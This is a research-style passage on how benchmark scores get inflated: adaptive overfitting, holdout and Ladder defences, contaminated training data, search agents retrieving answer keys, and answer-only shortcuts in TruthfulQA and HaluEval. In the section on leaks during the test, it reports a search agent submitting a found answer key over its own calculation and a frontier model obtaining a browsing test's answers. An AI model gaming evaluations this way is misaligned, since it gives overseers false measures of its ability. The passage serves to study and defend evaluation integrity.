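The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't find out exactly where it lies. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. Here it ensures that no single question has much influence on what the developer sees.

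The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value, even if each request depends on all the earlier answers. The number of requests can grow exponentially with the number of held-out questions, as long as few requests concern models that overfit. The number of overfitting models the method can handle grows at most with the square of the number of questions. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) tries to overcome this limit with a method that returns only yes or no. The guarantee also assumes that the held-out questions are a random sample and that developers have no other access to them.

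The theorem requires far too many held-out questions to apply directly. For 100 answers to be within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, with a budget of 10, it requires about 55 million. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their simulation used looser settings with 10,000 held-out examples, and the method still prevented the overfitting described above.

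In a language model benchmark, the published questions could serve as the training set and the private ones as the held-out set. But if a model had memorised the published questions, its scores on the two sets would differ on almost every request, and the budget would soon run out.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for competitions in which the organiser only needs to know the best score so far. The organiser scores each new submission on the hidden questions and compares the result with the participant's previous best. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score. For example, with a margin of 2 points and a best score of 60%, a submission that scores 61% leaves the leaderboard at 60%, while one that scores 64% appears as 64%.

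The published score can rise only a limited number of times (at most about 50 with a 2-point margin), so participants learn little even if they submit thousands of models. The majority-vote attack fails because the attacker can see which random lists set a new record, but not which of the others were slightly better than chance.

However the participant chooses the submissions, the Ladder guarantees that the published score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n questions, the error is of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), so it again grows slowly with the number of submissions. No method can achieve an error smaller than order √(log k / n). The Ladder's guarantee is still weak for tests of ordinary size. With 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, even the best choice of margin cannot guarantee an error below about 33 points.

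The experiments are more encouraging. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The standard method used by Kaggle, a competition platform, gave a strongly biased score, but the Ladder's bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of k random lists. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Both experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, by requiring an improvement of more than one standard error.

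The simplest form of the Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory that privately tests many variants, as has happened on a real leaderboard, would weaken the protection in the same way if the organiser scored each variant separately. The Ladder also hides small but real improvements, which is a drawback when the leading models have similar scores.

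Both remedies require an organiser who controls the hidden questions, so they cannot protect a fully published test such as TruthfulQA, which a developer can run privately as often as it likes. They also limit only what developers learn from scores, so they do not help if the questions and answers leak.

### The economic case for secrecy

Economists have modeled how people change their effort when they know how they will be judged. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues apply several of these economic models to AI tests. The benchmark's creator sets the rules first, and the developer then decides what to work on.

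Braverman and Garg (2020) analysed classifiers that people can spend resources to influence, as when a loan applicant changes details that affect a credit score. They measured efficiency as the classifier's accuracy minus what people spend on changing their details, and showed that maximising it requires some randomness in the classifier. Truong and colleagues liken this randomness to a hidden test whose questions change, so that the same model can get a different score each time. The questions have to be hidden, because a developer who knows them faces no randomness. Braverman and Garg doubted that secrecy alone would work, since some information always leaks over time.

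Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied rewards that depend on several measures with undisclosed weights. Suppose a factuality benchmark combines a closed-book score with a score for grounded answers. If the published weights are 80% and 20%, a developer will work mainly on closed-book questions. If the organiser says it will use either these weights or the reverse, but not which, a developer who dislikes risk will work on both. Ederer and colleagues show that this can beat the best transparent scheme if the developer is averse to risk and knows better than the organiser which measure is easier for it to improve. AI companies plausibly have this knowledge, but they may not be averse to risk, since a company may prefer to gamble on coming first. The same reasoning supports keeping some penalties for wrong answers unpublished, so that a developer cannot tune a model to one of them.

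Leaving a rule undecided is different from keeping it secret. A developer can try to guess a secret pass mark, but there is nothing to guess if the organiser has not yet chosen one. Truong and colleagues cite Bernheim and Whinston (1998), who showed that when some aspects of performance cannot be verified, it is often best to leave others unspecified too.

Openness works better than secrecy when preparing for the test also improves the model. If a benchmark's creator announces that it covers case law, a developer may train its next model on more court opinions, and the model will learn many facts that are not on the test. Keeping the topics secret would discourage this work. If the creator also publishes the questions, the easiest way to raise the score is to train on the answers, which improves little else.

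Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) describe a "price of opacity", in which a hidden classifier can be less accurate than an open one, particularly when its designer does not know what people believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that when groups pool what they know about a hidden rule, some can be better able to improve than others. By analogy, a company that submits many models, or shares results with others, could learn more about a private test than a small competitor.

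Truong and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's content should be private and its design public. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. This conclusion fits the distinction between announcing topics and publishing questions. But they count the scoring rules as content, and hiding those entirely would conflict with telling the model how errors count. The economic models support the conclusion only by analogy, because none of them was about language models. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on assumptions about who knows what and when.

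A later simulation shows one way a private test can mislead. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) modelled a market with six AI developers and 13 benchmarks, with language models making the companies' decisions. They compared each benchmark score with how well the same system met the needs of simulated users. Replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap between the two on ten benchmarks but widened it on three. One of the three was a medical test that mainly measured knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for reasoning, where the simulated systems were stronger, so scores rose without any benefit to users.

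This happened because Dave and colleagues assumed that the private questions weighted abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. When they made the weights identical, the consistent pattern disappeared. They had invented the weights, so the count of three in 13 does not apply to real benchmarks. The practical implication is only that an organiser should check that private questions measure the same thing as the published ones they replace.

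### How older tests held up

By the late 2010s, researchers had reused some image-recognition tests for almost a decade, and the theory suggested that the scores might be badly inflated. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this with new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test, later gains should have shrunk on new images. The paper's explanation for the drop is that the new images were slightly harder.

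Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided that complication by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set in two, usually at random. Participants see their scores on one part during the competition, and the other part determines the final ranking. In most competitions the two scores agreed closely, even with up to 35,000 submissions. Any overfitting typically raised the top submissions' accuracy by less than 1 point. Most of the exceptions had splits that were not random or very small test sets, including one that scored participants on only 90 examples during the competition. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, based on the competitions scored by accuracy.

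Several things could explain why the worst case did not occur, including similarity between models. Even without similarity, by the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the risk of any score being off by more than 1 point reached 5%. Mania and colleagues found that accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

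In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models, including small language models, on two image tasks and three language tasks. For each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, then chose the best one using either separate validation data or the test itself. Choosing on the test raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks. When every model had this advantage, the rankings barely changed. When only one model had it, that model moved up the ranking in 18 of 40 cases. A small inflation can therefore affect rankings on a leaderboard where some developers follow stricter rules than others.

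Based on these results, reuse alone will probably inflate scores by a few points at most if the questions stay private and developers see only a few scores. The results don't support the same conclusion about published factuality tests. TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience all have fewer questions than the recommended minimum. Fregonara and colleagues also tested only random search, in which each attempt ignores earlier results, and they warn that methods that learn from previous scores could overfit more. Their language models had at most 142 million parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots.

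The more important difference is that a language model may have been trained on web pages containing the test questions and their answers. In a Kaggle competition, the organiser withholds the test labels, so participants learn about them mainly through scores. In the majority-vote attack, 1,000 submissions raise the score only to about 71%, whereas a leaked answer key could raise it to 100% without any submissions. The older studies barely cover that risk.

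## Experiments with leaked test questions

To measure how a leak affects a score, researchers put test material into a model's training data, or where the model will find it during the test. They then compare its scores with those of a model that never saw the material. Most of these experiments use small open models because the researchers have to train the models themselves.

### Facts that exist only in the training text

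Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to create the invented events in FictionalQA. The model wrote 100 premises, expanded each into an outline of people, places and other details, and used each outline to write documents in five styles. It then wrote questions about each document, such as "Who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon?" (the answer is Thomas Bright). To remove guessable questions, the team had GPT-4o answer each one with and without the document, and tested models only on questions GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

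The team then continued training open Llama and Gemma models on the documents, but never on the questions, so a correct answer can't come from a memorised question. To check whether it comes from a learned fact, the team trained on documents covering two thirds of the events and asked multiple-choice questions about all of them. A model that had learned only individual facts should improve only on the events in its training documents.

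Llama 3.1 8B improved on both groups, from 31.9% to 45.3% on events in its training data and from 30.5% to 43.4% on events absent from it. The two gains differ by 0.5 percentage points, which is well within chance variation, so most of the improvement came from something other than learning the individual facts. The model probably learned what names and answers in these invented texts look like, which helps it rule out implausible options. Some options were very implausible, such as the wrong answers to the Waterfall Whisper question, which were "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". Llama got this question wrong before training and right afterwards, although its training data included nothing about the event.

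There is weak evidence that the models also learned facts. They predicted new documents slightly better if they had read other documents about the same events. But if the researchers had only compared scores before and after training, they would have attributed a 13-point gain to new knowledge. For the same reason, experiments with leaked questions need a comparison set of similar questions that the researchers did not leak.

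### Rephrased and translated questions

A leak can be a reworded copy of the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions of three well-known tests. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", from the mathematics set GSM8K, became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They aimed for versions that a standard text-matching filter would miss, then trained Meta's Llama 2 models on them.

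After training on reworded test questions but not the originals, the 13-billion-parameter version improved from 54.8% to 85.9% on the knowledge test MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A programming version of the same size improved from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of coding problems on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. These small models matched or beat the best model of the time. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions worked almost as well, with a score of 80.9% on the English originals.

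For MMLU, the models trained on the reworded test 16 times, with no other text mixed in. The experiment shows how far a score can rise under such extreme exposure, but a few paraphrases picked up in a web crawl would have a much smaller effect.

Training on the original test questions does not always help a model answer reworded versions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies it jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to roughly zero. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could hardly do mathematics, so they could not solve the problems once the memorised text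 changed. Yang's models were much larger and could probably already recognise a paraphrase.

MATH requires the model to write out a whole solution, and long solutions are harder to reproduce from memory. Schaeffer and colleagues made their models choose words more randomly, which makes a model more likely to depart from a memorised text. With 316 copies in training, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A typical SimpleQA answer is a few words long, so a model may need far fewer than 100 copies to remember it, although this experiment did not test factual questions.

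Leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that did not leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those, so this is a weak control. They estimated from real training data that about 4 items in 10,000 duplicate a test question in meaning. At that rate, accuracy on the unleaked MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

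If private questions closely resemble the published ones, a leak of the published set may raise scores on both, so comparing them would understate the leak's effect. The amount of spillover to unleaked questions depends on the test. Training on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the leaked half and 6.5 on the other. The spillover should be smaller for closed-book factual questions, because knowing who won one award rarely reveals who won another. But the FictionalQA results show that it can still be large for multiple-choice factual questions with poor wrong options.

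### Repetition, model size and further training

The effect of a leak depends on how often the questions appear in the training data and how much other data the model is trained on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice tests at random points in the data. They held out 10,000 questions as a control. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularised it.

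| Parameters | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Including four copies of a test question in the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by 16. When every model was trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the gap was wider, with gains of 5 and 20 points. Larger models memorise more from the same exposure, which is a reason to expect leaks to matter more as models grow.

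More training reduces the effect of leaked questions. When the smallest model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies no longer had a detectable effect. To see why, the researchers planted the questions early in training and tracked their effect as the model trained on new text. After five more Chinchilla amounts, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. Part of the advantage remained when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Questions spread evenly through training inflated scores more than questions bunched at the start or the end.

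Bordt and colleagues repeated the test on a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of each question to the training data raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Commercial developers also train well past the Chinchilla amount (Llama 3 70B was trained on more than ten times as much data), so a few copies early in pretraining may have little effect on the final model's accuracy. The researchers could not test this directly on models of that size.

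Later experiments found similar results. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Including four copies of the test questions raised accuracy by about 1 point and 144 copies raised it by 19, compared with 16 and 43 points for the similar-sized model in the table. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters that were identical except for text planted in one model's training data, including PopQA, a closed-book factual test. The models memorised a text less well when it made up a smaller share of the training data, and could forget it if it appeared only early in training.

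These studies stop at pretraining, but companies then train their models further to answer questions and follow instructions. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that this further training can bring back a leak's advantage after it seemed to have faded. They gave four small open models 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, with five copies each of GSM8K and a programming test planted in the first 2 billion. By the end, the leak gave almost no advantage. They then trained both the contaminated models and clean copies on practice questions that contained no leaked items. In nearly every case the contaminated model scored more than 2 points higher than the clean one, and in one case 4 points higher.

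The effect of the leak returned differently depending on the training method. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models had a larger lead on the leaked tests but gained nothing on comparable new ones. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also did somewhat better on the new tests, so part of their lead may have been real skill. The leaked items were good practice material and used the same prompt format as the test.

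The gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so by the method Kocyigit and Yildirim use for their error bars, two models near 50% accuracy can differ by almost 4 points through chance alone. The consistency across models is more convincing than any single gap, but they trained each version only once, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The results are still a good reason to doubt that forgetting during pretraining protects a released model's score from the effect of leaked questions.

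### Leaks during the test

A model that can search the web may find the test questions and answers while it is being tested. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in three Perplexity search agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They tested the agents on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using logs of every page the agents retrieved, they flagged a question if the address of any retrieved page contained both the name of the test and "huggingface", the name of a site that hosts many datasets.

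About 3.4% of questions were flagged on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. In one log, Sonar Deep Research found the answer key, compared it with its own calculation and submitted the key's answer instead.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which is much better evidence that the leak was responsible. Averaged over the whole exam, that drop is only about half a point. The effect was smaller on SimpleQA. Two of the agents got every flagged question right, but they also got about 93% of the others right, so the leak added less than 0.1 points to their overall scores.

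The researchers also varied which sites the agents could use. Without search, Sonar Deep Research's score fell by about two thirds on Humanity's Last Exam and by more than half on SimpleQA. Blocking only Hugging Face had a much smaller effect, so most of the benefit of search came from other sites. Much of that benefit is legitimate, since a search agent should find an encyclopedia page that answers a SimpleQA question. But scores also fell when the agents could use only pages dated before the test's release, so later pages, such as copies or discussions of the test, may also have helped. This evidence is only suggestive, because the date filter depends on incomplete information about when pages appeared. GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these conditions.

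Matching addresses misses copies on other sites and counts a visit to a dataset page even if the answer isn't visible there. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the content of the pages instead. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical tests and had a judge model decide whether a retrieved page gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent found the answer to almost a quarter of the questions. On most of the other tests, the share was below 3%.

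Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, but this figure is probably too high. It matches the gap between a search agent's accuracy on all 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its accuracy on those where the search results showed no sign of a benchmark page (20.8%). These are different sets of questions, and the agent found an actual answer to only three. Excluding those three questions, its accuracy was 23.3%, so the inflation from leaked answers was closer to 1.5 points.

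Finding an answer also makes little difference to a model's score if the model already knows it. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. A high leakage rate therefore does not show that scores are much inflated, particularly on an old test that models have nearly mastered.

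Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, deliberately planted answers, which makes their effect easier to isolate. They gave three open models a small searchable collection of documents and 135 questions from HotpotQA, which asks models to combine facts from Wikipedia. In one condition, they added a sentence with the correct answer to a document. In another, they added the same sentence with a plausible wrong answer. Accuracy was 19 to 26 points higher with the correct answer, but part of that gap comes from the wrong answer lowering accuracy.

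The leak also hid a difference between models. With no planted answer, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 5.0 points higher than the 14-billion-parameter version. When both had access to the correct answer, the larger model scored 0.6 points lower, which is effectively a tie.

In all these studies, the agents came across the answers during ordinary searching. At least one frontier model, however, has recognised a published browsing test while taking it and obtained the answers.

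### From planted leaks to commercial models

Researchers can also use planted leaks to test ways of correcting inflated scores, because they know how much was leaked and have a clean model for comparison. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) does this with the Hubble pairs. It simulates tests of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked, and treats the clean model's accuracy as the true score.

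Experiments with planted leaks can't measure how often real leaks occur, because the researchers decide how much to leak. Search logs give real rates, but only for the agents and tests examined. Han and colleagues found that agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in mid-2025, so even the modest rates found for Perplexity would not have applied to them.

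The best direct evidence of test questions in training data comes from open models. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, word for word, in data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team had screened its data for test questions but missed these, and has since corrected the error. Even a careful developer can therefore train on a large part of a test by accident, but one case is weak evidence of how common this is.

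Outsiders can only look for signs of a leak in a finished commercial model. To estimate how much the leak inflated its score, they would also need to know how many copies of the questions were in the training data, how much other text the model was trained on after them, and how the company trained it after that. Four copies raised scores by 16 points in one experiment and by 1 point in another, though the models were almost the same size.

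## Experiments that hide the question from the test-taker

A model can also score well on a multiple-choice test it has never seen if the options reveal which one is right. To check for this, researchers show a model or a simple program only the answer options, without the question, and count how often it picks the correct one. With four options, random guessing gets 25%. A higher score means the options carry some information about which answer is correct. A cue that lets a test-taker find the answer without the knowledge being tested is called a shortcut.

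### Guessing from the options alone

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, tried this on TruthfulQA in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), together with Mark Kurzeja. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. In shortened form, the options are:

1. smoking weed
2. drug use
3. smoking marijuana
4. the loss of innocence in children

Only one option can be correct, and options 1 and 3 mean the same thing, so a test-taker can rule out both. This raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. A test-taker can also pick the odd one out. Three of the options are about drugs, which leaves option 4, the right answer.

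The test-taker can also rule out an option that implies another one. When the question is whether water can be turned into wine, "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" can't be the only correct option, because "Yes, water can be turned into wine" would then be correct too.

The flaw comes from how the test developed. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA mainly for free-form answers and wrote many paraphrases of each reference answer to help with grading. These paraphrases then became options in the multiple-choice version. Originally, software measured the probability the model assigned to each option separately, so the options never appeared together. Evaluators later began listing all the options in one prompt, which makes both tricks possible.

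Turner analysed 256 of the multiple-choice questions. The combined rule in the table applies both tricks, then guesses from the options left by whichever trick leaves fewer.

| Method, without the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Striking out options that imply others | 49.2% |
| Picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Combined rule, in theory | 79.6% |
| Combined rule, as implemented | 66.6% |

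Both tricks failed on only 37 of the 256 questions. The theoretical figure depends on Turner's judgement of which options each trick removes, and knowing the right answer may make it easier to spot as the odd one out. In the implementation, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made those judgements without seeing the questions. Its score of 66.6% is therefore better evidence of what a test-taker could achieve, and is still three times the chance rate. At its release, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 60% when shown the questions.

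Turner later corrected some of the figures after Alex Cloud, another researcher, found a logical error in the elimination trick. Turner had first reported that elimination alone settles 38.2% of the questions, and revised this to 25% or more. Turner also warned that the 49.2% figure, and possibly the 79.6%, is slightly too high, but did not relabel the questions. The odd-one-out result does not depend on the faulty step.

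### Answer length in HaluEval

The same post describes an even simpler shortcut in *HaluEval*, a test of whether models can recognise hallucinations. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built it by having ChatGPT write false counterparts to 30,000 correct answers, dialogue replies and summaries. A model sees either the correct or the false text and must judge whether it contains a hallucination. Turner and Kurzeja compared ChatGPT's published accuracy with that of a rule that labels any text above a certain length as hallucinated.

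| Task | ChatGPT | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.6% | 93.3% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 82.6% |
| Summarisation | 58.5% | 67.4% |

For question answering, the cut-off was about 27 characters. Turner and Kurzeja chose each cut-off on the same data they used to measure accuracy, but this can't have inflated the results much, because each cut-off was a single number tuned on thousands of examples.

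The likely cause is the instructions for writing the false answers. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT that a false answer could have only "about 5 more words" than the right one, and many of the right answers were just a name or a date. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same flaw because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval.

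*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that two open models' wrong answers to ordinary factual questions tended to be longer than their correct ones, as in HaluEval. AUC is the probability that a rule rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length alone had an average AUC of 0.67 on one model's answers and 0.69 on the other's. On HaluEval's question-answering part, a rule based mostly on length reaches 0.97. HaluEval therefore greatly exaggerates a real tendency, and a hallucination detector that does well on it may be measuring little besides length.

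### The two-option version of TruthfulQA

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the January 2025 reply from TruthfulQA's creators, pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, so there is no odd one out. Each incorrect answer expresses the relevant misconception and, where possible, resembles the correct answer in format and length.

The benchmark's creators also tested whether models had been exploiting the old version. If its extra options had helped models find the answer, capable models should have done better with them. Nearly all models did better with two options, no model did much worse, and the two sets of scores were very highly correlated. They concluded that past results were probably valid.

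This is good evidence against heavy use of the shortcut but weak evidence against moderate use, because guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest should score about 61% on the old version and 75% on the new one. If it used the odd-one-out trick on the questions it doesn't know, with the 73% success rate in the table, it would score about 87% on the old version and 75% on the new one, and the drop would reveal the shortcut. But if it answered only 45% of those questions correctly with the shortcut, it would score 72.5% on the old version and still do better on the new one, even though the shortcut had added 11 points to its old score.

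The new version of TruthfulQA also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options from half of the dataset, without the questions. On the other half, the model picked the right answer 83% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

Part of that 83% may come from knowledge, because many TruthfulQA answers make sense without the question. A model given "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach" can pick the true one using facts about digestion. The question is therefore often unnecessary, but we can't tell from this result how much of the score comes from style.

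Namjoo and colleagues separated the two by using a classifier that can't know any facts. For each answer it receives only six numbers:

- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- the number of negations
- the rate of hedging words, such as "may" or "usually"
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the share of words that are distinct

The classifier, a logistic regression, correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, with an AUC of 0.715. The researchers kept both answers to each question together when they split the data, so the classifier was never tested on a question it had seen in training. It judged each answer separately instead of choosing between two, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with Chandak's 83%.

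Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, but only 6% of the false ones do. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. True answers contain more negation partly because the truthful reply to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, so even an appropriate negation can reveal which answer is true.

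### Removing the pairs that give the answer away

Namjoo and colleagues propose an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that deletes the pairs responsible for most of the leak. It starts from all 790 pairs in the two-option version and works as follows:

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to the remaining pairs and note how much weight it gives each feature.
2. For each pair, measure how far the true answer differs from the false one on each feature, in units of that feature's standard deviation.
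3. Give each pair a score. For every feature on which the pair differs in the same direction as the test as a whole, multiply the size of the difference by the size of the classifier's weight, then add up the results. Features that differ in the opposite direction count zero.
4. Delete the pair with the highest score and repeat from step 1 until the classifier's AUC on held-out answers is at most 0.53.
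5. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above 0.53. Continue until no more can return.

For example, true answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations than false ones. A pair whose true answer begins with "No" and whose false answer has no negation will therefore score highly and probably be removed early. A pair with the negation in the false answer gets no points for that feature and helps balance the test.

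The algorithm kept 476 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and later restored. The classifier's accuracy on these 476 pairs was 52.2%, barely distinguishable from chance. Refitting the classifier after every deletion is essential. When the researchers scored the pairs only once and deleted them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

Across 14 open models, rankings on the smaller, cleaned test and the full test had a correlation of 0.915 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.99), where 1 means an identical order. Random sets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full test, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set, so the cleaning changed the ranking little more than shrinking the test would have. The models were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters.

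The cleaning changed what the test covers. It kept 14 of 16 questions about misquotations but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. A developer who wants to cover superstitions and folk beliefs may prefer to rewrite the answers to such questions instead of deleting the questions, although someone would have to check the new answers for accuracy.

A test that passes one audit can also fail another. Chandak and colleagues cite GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of the common-sense test HellaSwag on which models prompted with only the options were less accurate. But the model that Chandak's team trained on the options scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The 476 remaining TruthfulQA pairs could have the same problem, since a trained language model can use far more than six features. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't certify a test as free of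 shortcuts.

Wrong options written by a language model seem to make it easier to pick the right answer without the question. MMLU-Pro expands the knowledge test MMLU from four options per question to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo generated many of the new ones. Without the questions, Chandak's trained model scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, although random guessing would score 25% on MMLU and only 10% on MMLU-Pro.

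### Do models use these shortcuts?

A developer could use these shortcuts to raise a score without making a model more truthful, but the existence of the shortcuts does not show that any developer or model has used them. A model that can guess from the options alone may still rely on the question when it is shown.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this by pairing questions that have the same two options but different right answers. The options might be "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one question and the rain for the other. A test-taker who ignores the questions can do no better than chance. They found 820 such questions in six common-sense tests and gave them to 12 open models.

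The models often beat chance on the original tests when they saw only the options. But when they also saw the questions, their ranking on the paired set was almost the same as on the original tests, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.9. If some models had owed their high rank to shortcuts, they should have ranked lower on the paired set. Shortcuts could still have helped all the models equally, because that would leave the ranking unchanged. The rank correlation for the pruned TruthfulQA has the same limitation.

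Success without the question doesn't always mean the test is flawed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 newer models on three tests and read samples of their written reasoning. All 12 scored well above chance with only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen, but the hidden question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

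More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Guessing the question correctly takes real knowledge of the subject. However, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out that some models had seen the tests in training. An earlier study, *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), found no strong evidence that memorised test questions explained this kind of success.

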